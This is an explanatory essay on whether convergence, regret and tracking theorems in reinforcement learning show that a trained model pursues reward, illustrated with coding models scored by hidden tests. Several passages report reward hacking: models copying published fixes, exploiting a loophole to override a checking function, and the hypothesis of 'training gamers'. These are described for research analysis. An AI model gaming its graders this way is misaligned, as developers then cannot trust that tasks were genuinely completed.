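# What convergence and regret theorems show about a model's goals when its reward keeps changing

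## What is being claimed when a trained model is said to want reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its behaviour a score, called the reward, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers of large language models use it to train chatbots, coding assistants and agents that operate other software. There are theorems about how well a reinforcement learning algorithm does as training goes on, and some of them cover rewards that change during training. Whether these theorems show that the finished model wants reward, as people often assume, depends on what "wants reward" means. The phrase covers several claims that need quite different evidence.

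### A coding model scored by tests

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of how bug-fixing language models exploit their training tasks, describes the usual set-up. Developers give the model an old version of a public software project and the report of a bug that its programmers later fixed. They hold back tests that fail on the old code and pass after the fix. The model reads files, runs commands and edits code. When it finishes, a program runs the hidden tests on the result.

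One such attempt is an episode. The state at a given step consists of the bug report, the current code, and the output of the commands so far. An action is whatever the model does next, such as opening a file or changing a line. The reward here is 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they do not, though finer scales exist. *SimHack* (2026), a paper on predicting cheating before training starts, uses a reward of 0.5 for code that compiles plus 3 for code that passes either the full tests or a weaker check, which the researchers included as a deliberate loophole.

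The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes it as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86 now, and after 17 steps for 0.84, so the shorter route to the same result has a slight edge.

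A policy is the rule that maps what the model has observed to what it does. In a language model, the policy is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The update rule is the training procedure that changes those weights in response to reward, and it is not part of the policy. In Murphy's notation, the policy takes the agent's internal state and outputs an action, while a separate learning algorithm takes the old weights, the action and the reward and outputs new weights.

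*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a family of coding and agent models, shows how an update works. The model attempts each task 16 times, and the update rule compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If four attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Leaving some refinements aside, the rule then shifts the weights to make the actions in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less so. The 0.75 is used only in that calculation, and the model never receives it as input, during the attempt or afterwards. Once training ends, the weights stop changing, though the policy may still have memory within an episode.

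### How the reward changes during training

The grader is whatever assigns the reward. It may be a test suite, a person, a rubric (a list of written criteria) or a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Developers often change or replace the grader during training.

A reward model learns from a sample of responses, and it goes out of date as training changes the policy and new responses look less like that sample. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) attributes unreliable rewards to this drift. The common remedy is to work in rounds. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes each round as fitting a reward model to people's preferences, training the policy against it, then sampling new pairs of responses from the updated policy. It lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA series among the systems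 that have used this approach. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) interleaves updates to the reward model with updates to the policy. In both cases, the policy generates the data used to train the reward model that will later score it. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this feedback loop as a game between the policy and the reward model.

Rubrics also become less useful as the policy improves. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write video scripts and used a second model to score each script against a rubric. Once every script in a group earns full marks on a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every score, and the update rule cancels it by subtracting the average. The researchers replaced such criteria during training. The best-performing version replaced them with checks for flaws that some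 scripts still had, and it beat training on fixed rubrics by 3.82 points on a 100-point scale. The same script could therefore earn different rewards early and late in the run, although the update rule stayed the same and the rubric was never part of the policy's input. *MetaRubric* (2026) keeps the rubric fixed during each stage of training and reweights and rewords it between stages. Most rubric-based methods still keep the rubric fixed while the policy trains, according to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026).

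Test suites need repair when they are wrong or when models find ways around them. Before training, the MiMo team rewrote or dropped tests for requirements that the task description never mentioned. During training, it audited the model's attempts for cheating, such as installing a newer release of the software and copying the published fix, and used the findings to close the leaks. A grader also gave zero reward to attempts confirmed as cheating. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports similar repairs after models recovered fixes from a project's version history. Deleting a leaked file changes the environment, not the grader, but the effect on training is much the same because a course of action that used to earn reward no longer does.

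### Two readings of "the model maximises reward"

Murphy writes, as textbooks do, that the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. This agent chooses among policies, while the trained coding model chooses among edits and commands. So "the model maximises reward" can mean either that training selects policies that score well or that the policy itself aims at the score.

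*Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay adapted from a 2019 talk, distinguishes being optimised for something from optimising for it. Its simplest example is a bottle cap, which people have refined for a purpose but which pursues nothing. Its more worrying example is human beings, whom evolution selected for replication but most of whom care about other things. A later essay, *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, draws the same distinction by describing how training works. Training collects episodes, scores them and alters the weights, so reward is used to select weights, and the model never receives it as a dog receives a biscuit.

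That much is right, and it means the second reading doesn't follow from the first. But both essays also draw a stronger conclusion that the mechanics do not support. *Utility ≠ Reward* holds that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective, because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* calls it obvious that any goal the model learns will be something other than getting more reward. Yet a policy could pursue reward without direct access to it, just as a student can write for the examiner without seeing the marking scheme. A language model has processed a great deal of text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning, and it can often work out from the task how it will be scored. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the term "training gamers" for models that understand the process that trains them and optimise for reward on the episode,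 where "reward" means whatever signal the process uses to compute its updates. Training may or may not produce such a policy, so the second reading is a hypothesis about what a particular network has learned and needs to be tested.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose the coding model has two graders. The hidden tests grade tasks from one team, and an automated reviewer grades tasks from another. The reviewer rewards working patches, with extra reward for short ones. Each task opens with the team's name, so the model could in principle tell which grader applies. The second reading can then be divided into steps.

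| Claim | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How much reward a policy or a training run earns | The model earns 90% of the available reward |
| Information | Something inside the model differs according to which reward applies | Its internal activity differs between test-graded and reviewer-graded tasks |
| Use | This internal difference causes the model to act differently | Remove the difference, and the patches change |
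| Goal | The model chooses actions because it expects them to bring something about, such as reward | It writes a short patch because it expects the reviewer to pay for one |

The performance claim can be true on its own. A lookup table that pairs every bug report in the training set with a short, correct patch would earn full marks from either grader. But the information claim would be false, because the table has no entry for the team's name and nothing in it varies with the grader.

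A neural network could write exactly the same patches but register the team's name in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A researcher could then train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to recover the active grader nearly every time, even though the patches would still be the same for both teams. The information claim would be true of this network, but the use claim would be false. This gap also occurs in real networks. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts a 2021 experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a network's internal representation and measured the effect on its behaviour. As a control, they removed the same number of directions at random. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.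 *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar distinction in philosophy, Harding's proposal that information about a feature counts as representation only if the system uses it to perform its task.

A third model writes long, defensive patches for the first team and short ones for the second, and stops doing so when a researcher erases the internal record of the team's name. The use claim is true of this model, but the goal claim may still be false, because the model may have two habits and a mechanism that selects between them by team. Animals can also have habits that are selected by a cue. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, trained rats to make a different response to each of two signals, with the same outcome for both. The rats matched response to signal, but their responding did not adjust when the experimenters made the outcome less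 valuable.

That last step is the standard way psychologists separate goals from habits. They devalue the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes. Unchanged behaviour doesn't by itself show a habit, because the devaluation may have failed. In several earlier experiments, people kept pressing a key for food after eating their fill of it, which looked like habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) replaced the food with money and turned one of the outcomes into a loss. Most participants then changed their behaviour, and habit-like responding was more common where the devaluation had worked poorly or the participant had misunderstood the instructions. A model that behaves the same after being told that its grader has changed might likewise have a habit, or it might not have understood what it was told.

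A model that edits a line because it expects the edit to stop a crash has a goal other than reward. A model seeks reward only if it represents the grader and chooses actions by what it believes the grader rewards, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Cheating alone does not establish this. *MiMo-V2.6* quotes the written reasoning behind five attempts to get hold of a published fix. All five excerpts mention finding the fix or the newer code, and none mentions tests or a score. The excerpts are short and written reasoning can leave things out, but they fit a model that wants to fix the bug by the quickest route at least as well as one that wants reward. A model that does seek reward may still earn very little if it misunderstands the grader.

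### What happens when the grading stops

These models can have identical reward records in training and still behave differently afterwards. Suppose the developers switch the graders off. The habit-driven model keeps writing patches as before, and so does a model that aims at working code. A reward-seeking model that learns nobody is scoring its patches no longer has reward as a reason to write them, so what it does next depends on its other goals. Or suppose the reviewer starts rewarding long comments, and the documentation mentions this. The reward-seeking model can change its patches immediately, while the habit-driven model needs further training first.

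Small experiments already show policies behaving differently from what their training reward seemed to teach. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* describes one by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards throughout training. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models moving through a grid fetched a key, unlocked a door and reached the goal 99.2% of the time. The key still influenced their behaviour when there was no door and the key was useless.

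*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a case closer to the coding model. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models were trained with a sentence in the prompt that pointed out how to override the checking function. Both used the loophole at rates near 100%, but the cheating almost disappeared when the sentence was removed at test time. The paper interprets this as evidence that the behaviour depended on the prompt and was not deeply learned. Either a habit triggered by the sentence or a model that seeks reward but does not think of the loophole unless the prompt points it out would produce this result.

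## What do convergence and regret theorems prove?

Convergence theorems describe where a learning algorithm ends up if it runs forever, and regret theorems give an upper limit on how much reward it misses along the way. One of the earliest convergence theorems in reinforcement learning, from 1992, is about a table of numbers.

### A convergence theorem in full

The table belongs to an algorithm called Q-learning. It has one entry for each combination of a state and an action. The entry Q(x, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state x and choosing the best actions from then on. After each action the learner sees a reward r and a new state y, and adjusts the entry it has just used:

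Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(y, b) ]

The bracketed term is a new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the highest discounted value currently estimated for any action b in the new state. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards that estimate.

Murphy traces the updates in a world of three positions in a column, where moving down from the lowest earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All entries start at 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 1. In the first episode the learner reaches the reward by chance, and the entry for moving down from the lowest position becomes 1. In the second, the entry for moving down from the middle becomes 0.9. In the third, the entry for moving down from the top becomes 0.81. A learner that picks the largest entry at each position now goes straight to the reward.

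Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry converges, with probability 1, to its correct value Q*(x, a) under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the average reward and the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action.
- The rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
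- For each state and action, the step sizes on successive tries satisfy Σαᵢ = ∞ and Σαᵢ² < ∞.
- The learner stores its estimates in a look-up table, with a separate entry for each pair.

The first condition requires a fixed reward. If developers replace the grader halfway through training, the same action in the same state starts to earn a different average reward. The table then has no single Q* to converge to, unless the state records which grader applies.

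The step sizes have to be large enough in total to correct any starting error. Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on are too small, so the starting guess keeps half its weight forever. The steps also have to shrink fast enough for random noise in the rewards to average out, which a constant step of 0.1 does not do. Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both requirements. They suit a fixed reward but adjust slowly when the reward changes, because by the thousandth try a new reward moves the entry only about a thousandth of the way toward it.

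Watkins and Dayan say the most important condition is that the learner keeps trying every action forever. They concede that this is a strong condition, but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. An action the learner has never tried might be the best, and a finite number of noisy trials can mislead. Q-learning can leave open how the learner keeps trying every action, because it learns about the best action whichever one the learner takes. Singh et al. point out that proofs for algorithms that learn only from the policy they are following must specify the exploration in more detail. The coding model's update is one of these algorithms, since it learns from the model's own attempts.

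The last condition excludes neural networks, which share weights between states. Watkins had already shown in 1989 that Q-learning may not converge correctly without the table.

The theorem is secure. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved a version of it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Serious mistakes in published convergence proofs partly motivated the work. A major result in a 2012 paper, for example, turned out to be entirely wrong. The checked version assumes a fixed reward function and a fixed rule for choosing actions during learning. It does not cover policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The coding model's update is a policy gradient method.

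### Static and dynamic regret

A regret theorem compares the reward a learner collects with what a comparator would have collected. The analyst chooses the comparator. Let J_t(π) be the expected reward of policy π in episode t, under the reward that applies in that episode, and let π_t be the learner's policy at the time. Murphy's definitions then amount to the following, with each sum running from episode 1 to episode T:

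static regret = max_π Σ J_t(π) − Σ J_t(π_t)

dynamic regret = Σ max_π J_t(π) − Σ J_t(π_t)

The static comparator is the single policy that would have done best over the whole run, while the dynamic comparator can use a different policy in each episode.

Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 for a long patch and 0 for a short one during 60 episodes, and a new grader does the reverse for the next 40. Nothing in the task shows which grader applies. The best fixed policy always writes long patches and scores 60, while the dynamic comparator scores 100. A learner that switches to short patches ten episodes late scores 90. Its dynamic regret is 10, and its static regret is −30 because it beat the best fixed policy. If each task included a label for its grader, one fixed policy could score 100, and the two kinds of regret would be equal.

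Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average regret per episode falls towards zero. For example, if a learner's regret after T episodes is √T, its total regret is 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per episode. A learner with sublinear regret can still make mistakes forever. One that fails completely in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and is perfect otherwise, has a regret of about √T.

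Sublinear dynamic regret also requires some limit on how much the reward changes. If a grader secretly tosses a coin before each episode to decide whether long or short patches earn a point, any learner averages half a point per episode, and its dynamic regret grows at the same rate. Its static regret can still be sublinear, since no fixed policy does much better than chance. Theorists therefore state dynamic bounds in terms of a variation budget, the total distance between successive versions of the environment.

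For a problem small enough for a table, Murphy gives the best achievable worst-case regret as roughly √(HSAT), where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T now the total number of steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed T, so the bound is informative only once T exceeds H × S × A. A language model's state is usually far longer than ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and even ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰ different texts. Bounds for neural networks replace S with a measure of how complex the network's possible functions are.

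### Same outputs, different internals

The Q-learning theorem concerns an infinite sequence of tables produced by an update rule, while a regret bound concerns the sum of rewards earned by a learner whose policy keeps changing. Neither result on its own guarantees that the single frozen policy developers release after training is good, because the sequence may still be far from its limit when training stops, and a learner with small total regret can still have a bad final episode.

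Even a theorem that did guarantee a good final policy would not describe how the network works. The probability of an episode is a product:

p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · …

The environment determines the p factors, and the policy enters only through π(a | s), the probability of each action in each state. Expected reward is the average return over all possible episodes, weighted by these products. So if two networks give the same probabilities for every input, they have the same expected reward and regret, and either both are optimal or neither is. This is true even if one network predicts the grader's score for several patches and chooses the patch with the highest prediction, while the other retrieves a memorised patch.

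The same holds for a whole training run. If we replace every network in the sequence with one that has the same outputs but different internals, every statement about the reward earned or the policies' convergence remains true. We have to replace the network at every step because updates depend on the weights, so after a single replacement the next update might produce a different policy. The theorems therefore support claims about performance, but they cannot by themselves establish a claim about the model's goals, because that claim can be true of one network and false of its replacement.

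Theory for language models has the same form. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) bounds the difference in expected reward between a comparator policy and the trained policy. The bound depends on how far probability distributions over responses diverge and on a coverage term that relates the comparator to the model before reinforcement learning. All of these terms can be calculated from output probabilities.

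Q-learning is only an apparent exception. Its theorem is about a table inside the learner that does estimate future reward, but the programmer put the table there, and the policy needs only the ranking of its entries. If someone doubles every entry and adds 5, the entries are wrong as estimates of reward, but the learner picks the same actions. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also uses the table's convergence to show that always taking the highest-valued action becomes optimal in the limit. The same result would hold if the table were replaced by a list of the best actions, with no reward estimates.

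### Turner's argument about exploration

Swapping networks leaves behaviour unchanged, so it does not address a worry about behaviour. If training did converge to an optimal policy, and tampering with the grader earned the most reward, the trained model would tamper, whatever its internals. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against this inference too. It defines a "reward optimizer" by its choices, as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward, so such an agent need not represent reward.

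Turner's example uses value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from the values of the states it can lead to. According to Murphy, each sweep multiplies the largest error by the discount factor γ or less, so with γ at 0.9 the error falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 sweeps. In the example, taking cocaine is hugely rewarding, but the nearest supply is on the other side of the world. The high value spreads backwards from state to state until it reaches your current one, and the optimal policy is to travel there. Turner argues that people don't behave like this because they never try everything. An artificial agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so real agents won't explore that way, and the convergence theorems don't apply to them.

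The conclusion is right, but the argument confuses the theorem for value iteration with the one for Q-learning. Only the Q-learning theorem requires endless exploration. Value iteration doesn't explore, because it starts with a complete description of the environment and its rewards, which real agents lack. Self-destruction is a weaker obstacle in a simulated coding task, because the developers can restore the files and start again, which Watkins and Dayan's theorem allows. The number of possible states is a more basic obstacle, since no training run can visit 10⁵⁰ states once, let alone infinitely often.

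In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. "Model-free" means that the learning algorithm doesn't predict how the environment will respond. This excludes value iteration, which plans with a known model, and Q-learning, which learns values and derives its policy from them. So the essay's conclusion now applies only to algorithms that neither theorem covers.

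Turner made a larger concession in 2025. In the original essay, he asked why an agent early in training would think "this will lead to reward" any more than it would think "this will make the wall blue". He now accepts that pretraining on text can supply thoughts about reward from the start, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them, though he still considers the question an empirical one. The concession weakens the argument from exploration, because a pretrained model may consider what the grader wants during an ordinary attempt. But the theorem still does not apply, because its conditions remain unmet.

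### Which replies concern the theorems?

One dispute in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* is about the exploration condition. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that incomplete exploration would lead an agent to pursue task completion instead of reward, unless the two matched perfectly in practice. Real graders make mistakes, so ordinary training already includes episodes where the two differ. Steve Byrnes replied that they might match in the first episodes an agent encounters, and that an agent that had come to care about the task and understood its situation could then avoid the cases where they differ. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible when small differences are everywhere, as when a model can nearly always get a slightly better rating by working out what the human rater will like.

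Finnveden's point is persuasive for small, frequent differences, because a model can hardly avoid them, but much less persuasive for tampering that never occurs in training. Neither side relies on convergence to an optimal policy, so the dispute is about which behaviours training will sample, which may vary by environment.

Christiano also argued that a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world would tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Because training pushes reward up, this is some reason to expect it to produce a reward-seeking model, though Christiano acknowledged that this is not a theorem. Suppose the hidden tests are faulty on 2% of coding tasks, so that correct patches fail and patches written to suit the tests pass. A model that anticipates the tests could score up to two percentage points higher than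 one that tries to complete the task, and training could reinforce that behaviour. But a model with a habit of writing odd patches for those tasks could score just as high. The argument therefore also assumes that training can find the reward-seeking model and that it favours that model over others with the same score.

Planning algorithms provide a different kind of counterexample. Turner imagined an agent, trained to fetch raspberries, that avoids a much more rewarding blueberry because it foresees that the reward would change its values. Jacob Cannell answered that an agent that can predict its future updates could also predict the reward, and that a sensible planner would go for the blueberry. Cannell was willing to bet on EfficientZero, which searches possible futures with a learned model, but did not report a test.

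A planner pursues reward explicitly if its code predicts the reward from each course of action and selects the highest. The code is then the evidence for its goal, and no convergence theorem is needed. Turner accepts that AIXI, an idealised agent defined as a reward-maximiser, has this goal, but denies that real training leads to anything like AIXI. Practical planners, however, tend to look only a few steps ahead and use a learned estimate for the rest, and that estimate can differ from the true reward.

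A model-free training algorithm also doesn't have to produce a model-free policy. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and there is a 1% chance that they swap before each press. Policy gradient training could produce a network that uses its memory of recent rewards to infer which button is now better, even with its weights frozen. If two unrewarded presses follow a long run of rewards, the probability that the buttons have swapped is about 20%. It rises to about 51% after a third, so the best policy then switches buttons. A network without memory or any other sign of the swap would need further training to switch.

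This refutes any general claim that model-free training cannot produce a policy that pursues reward, but it does not show that training usually does so. For training to produce one, the network must have a memory, its input must include the payouts or some other evidence of them, and training must include enough swaps to make adapting worthwhile. Even then, a fixed rule that maps recent successes and failures to a button could produce exactly the same presses as a network that calculates expected payouts. Which of the two emerges depends on the network and its training, and cannot be determined from a convergence theorem.

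## Does keeping up with a changing reward show that a model aims at it?

When the reward keeps changing, there is no single best policy to converge to, so theorists ask how closely a learner can follow the best policy as it changes. Their answers, called tracking bounds, can make the learner sound as if it is pursuing something. Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025) write in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* that "the agent chases a moving target". Their agent is an algorithm that keeps rewriting its policy, so it matters whether the chasing is done by the algorithm or by the policy. This is easy to see with a policy that consists of one number.

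### A policy that is one number

The policy outputs the number *a* at every step. The reward is minus the squared distance from *a* to the grader's target, so an exact match earns 0 and a miss by 2 earns −4. The target rises by 0.01 per step.

The update rule needs only scores. At each step it scores two trial outputs, a + 0.05 and a − 0.05, and moves a by half the difference. If a is 0 and the target is 0.1, the trials score −0.0025 and −0.0225. The difference is 0.02, so a rises by 0.01. Each step closes a tenth of the gap between a and the target, whatever the gap's size.

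When the gap is wider than 0.1, an update moves a by more than 0.01 and the gap shrinks. When it is narrower, the update moves a by less than 0.01 and the gap grows. The gap therefore settles at 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and the reward for a stays at −0.01 per step as long as the target keeps rising and the updates continue.

If we now freeze the policy, the target keeps moving, and after 100 steps the gap is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. The reward on that step is −1.21, and the average reward over the 100 steps is about −0.45. Freezing removed nothing from a, which was also a fixed output at each step before the freeze. The update rule did all the tracking by comparing the scores. Since a is a number with no input, memory or options to choose between, it cannot seek anything.

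### The tracking bound, term by term

Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proved a bound in October that covers this example and many harder ones. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. At step t there is a function Fₜ, and the learner tries to stay near its fixed point. It holds an estimate xₜ, receives a noisy reading of Fₜ(xₜ), and moves a fraction η of the way towards it:

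xₜ₊₁ = (1 − η) xₜ + η [Fₜ(xₜ) + noise]

Each function must be affine, meaning linear plus a constant. It must also bring any two points closer together, to at most 1 − κ times their original distance, for some κ above 0 and no greater than 1. In the one-number example, Fₜ returns the current target whatever the input, so κ is 1, and η is 0.1. The theorem limits the expected squared distance from the estimate to the fixed point, summed over T steps:

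total squared error ≤ D²/(ηκ) + ητσ²T/(κ(2 − ηκ)) + W/(η²κ²)

The first term comes from the starting error, where D is the initial distance from the target. If a starts 1 away, this term is 10 however long the run lasts, so it adds less to the average error in longer runs.

The noise term grows with T because every reading adds new noise. Here σ² is an upper bound on the variance of each reading, and τ is 1 if the errors are independent and larger if they persist from one step to the next.

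The last term accounts for lag. W is the sum of the squares of the fixed point's moves. In the example, each move adds 0.01² = 0.0001 to W. Dividing by η² gives 0.01 per step, the square of the steady gap of 0.1.

The step size η pulls noise and lag in opposite directions. Suppose the readings of the target now carry independent noise with a variance of 1. Leaving out the starting error, the bound allows these average squared errors per step:

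| Step size η | Noise | Lag | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.000 | 1.005 |
| 0.06 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.059 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.0004 | 0.334 |

Khodadadian's formula for a good step size, (2W/κτσ²T)^(1/3), gives about 0.06 here. No choice of η removes the error altogether.

Because W squares the moves, the bound is much larger for a sudden change than for a gradual one. A target that jumps by 1 adds 1 to W, while one that covers the same distance in 100 equal steps adds 0.01. With η at 0.1 and no noise, the lag term is 100 for the jump and 1 for the gradual change. The actual errors in the example come to about 5 and 0.9, so the bound is nearly exact for slow drift but very loose for a jump, such as when one grader replaces another.

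Khodadadian applies the theorem to estimates of how much reward a given policy will earn. In a problem with a single state, κ is 1 minus the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, κ is 0.01, and if the value being estimated rises by 0.01 per step, the estimate ends up 10 behind it instead of 0.1. These estimates are part of the training procedure, like the table in Q-learning.

For a one-dimensional version with Gaussian noise, and over a stated range of target movement, no estimator can improve on a well-chosen constant step by more than a constant factor, however it works inside and even if it sees all the data in advance. Near-optimal tracking is therefore not a sign of sophistication, since a rule that repeatedly closes a fixed fraction of the gap achieves it.

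A bound on total error, like a regret bound, doesn't show how good the final policy is. In *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021) bound the expected error at each step, with the same three parts. Their results also cover targets that move in response to the learner, as happens when developers retrain a reward model on the policy's own outputs. In that case the learner tracks an equilibrium, which may not be the best policy. The theorems assume a loss shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, which neural networks generally lack. Even when that assumption holds, the guarantee for a policy frozen at step 500 covers only the reward at that step and stops applying as the reward changes.

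Freezing can also be gradual. *Non-asymptotic Error Bounds For Constant Stepsize Stochastic Approximation For Tracking Mobile Agents* (Kumar, Borkar and Shetty, 2019) explains that an algorithm eventually loses track of a moving target if its step sizes shrink as Q-learning's convergence theorem requires. With step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a would be about 5 behind the target after 1,000 steps, and the gap would still be growing.

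### A cap on total change

Dynamic regret measures the same kind of success by lost reward instead of distance. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) consider a gambler with K slot machines who plays one per round and sees only that machine's payout, which lies between 0 and 1. The machines' average payouts can change at any time, but the largest change in any machine's average from each round to the next, summed over all T rounds, must stay within a variation budget V.

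Their algorithm keeps a weight for each machine. It raises the weight when the machine pays, plays machines with larger weights more often, and reserves some plays for machines picked at random. At regular intervals it resets the weights to be equal. For two machines, a budget of 3 and 5,000 rounds, their formula sets the interval at about 157 rounds. Choosing the interval involves the same compromise as choosing η, because old payouts mislead once a machine has changed, but a few recent payouts give only a noisy estimate.

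The theorem limits the algorithm's worst-case dynamic regret:

dynamic regret ≤ C (K log K · V)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

C is a constant that does not depend on K, V or T. If V stays fixed, going from 1,000 rounds to a million multiplies the bound by 100 and the number of rounds by 1,000, so the average loss allowed per round falls to a tenth. In simulations with two machines whose payouts rose and fell in waves, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. Besbes and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) by more than a constant factor. If V grows in proportion to T, regret does too.

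In *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved a lower limit for problems with many states. It depends on the budget and the length of the run in the same way. Jali and colleagues come closest to the coding model's training, because they analyse a policy gradient method. Their bound grows as T^(5/6), so the loss per round falls more slowly, and they still assume a table of states and actions. Theorists still prove bounds of this kind. Xiaojin Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, separates the loss due to noisy payouts from the loss due to checking on machines that may have improved while nobody was playing them. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, includes a dynamic regret theorem that compares the agent with the best policy for each episode, with a penalty for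 straying from a reference policy.

The proofs can contain errors. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, found a flaw in several published bounds for a related problem. They left the algorithms unchanged and could repair the bounds only by weakening the rate from T^(2/3) to T^(3/4).

The bound of Besbes and colleagues has the same logical form as Khodadadian's. Each theorem shows that, for any sequence of rewards or targets that changes by no more than a given amount, a particular learning procedure loses no more than a given total. Neither theorem describes the internals of any policy the procedure produces.

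The word "policy" can hide this, because in Besbes and colleagues' paper it means the whole rule from past payouts to the next choice, including the reweighting and the restarts. For a language model, most of that is the update rule. Besbes and colleagues write that their policy adapts quickly to changes in the rewards, and by this they mean the reweighting. Freezing the weights halfway through an interval would leave only a fixed probability of choosing each machine.

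A procedure can also track a changing reward without detecting the changes. Jali and colleagues distinguish active methods, which try to detect changes, from passive ones, which adapt without detecting them. Their own method is passive, and restarting on a schedule is one passive approach.

### Does the number represent the target?

A good objection to treating a as inert is that it carries information about the target, much as a thermometer carries information about temperature. While training runs, a is a weighted average of past targets, in which the latest counts for 10%, the one before for 9%, and so on. Anyone who knows how the target moves can find its present position by adding 0.1 to a. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long philosophical tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information, and connects it to the use of probes on language models.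 If carrying information were enough for representation, a would represent the target.

Stopping there would leave error unexplained. On the crudest causal theory, an inner state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Since paper caused the state, the theory implies that it represents cats or crumpled paper, so the person has made no mistake. Likewise, if a faulty score sent a to 7 while the target was at 3, a would still correctly represent whatever sent it there.

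Fred Dretske began with a stricter relation, indication. One state indicates another if, in the local conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor only if nothing else in the area, such as a squirrel, rings doorbells. But indication still leaves no room for error, so Dretske added a function. A state represents something if evolution or learning recruited it both to indicate that thing and to cause some movement. A state can fail to perform its function, so a representation can be wrong.

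Ruth Millikan looks instead at the consumer, the system that uses the representation. When a beaver splashes its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. The splash means danger because diving in response helped past beavers when there was danger, even if many splashes were false alarms.

Training could in principle confer functions of this kind, since Dretske allowed learning to do so and training selects weights by their results. In the example, though, it selected a single output. Dretske's indicators enter different states for different conditions, as part of the visual system does for lines at different angles, but the frozen policy has only one state. The complete training set-up does enter different states for different targets, and a generous reading of Dretske could count the value of *a* as that system's representation of the target. That representation would belong to the training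 run, which includes the update rule, whereas developers release only the policy.

An out-of-date record of where the target was is not an attempt to hit it, so the frozen a would not be aiming at the target even if it still represented it. A defender of Millikan might argue that it does still represent the target, but wrongly, because things keep their historical functions when they break down. A failing heart, for example, still has the function of pumping blood.

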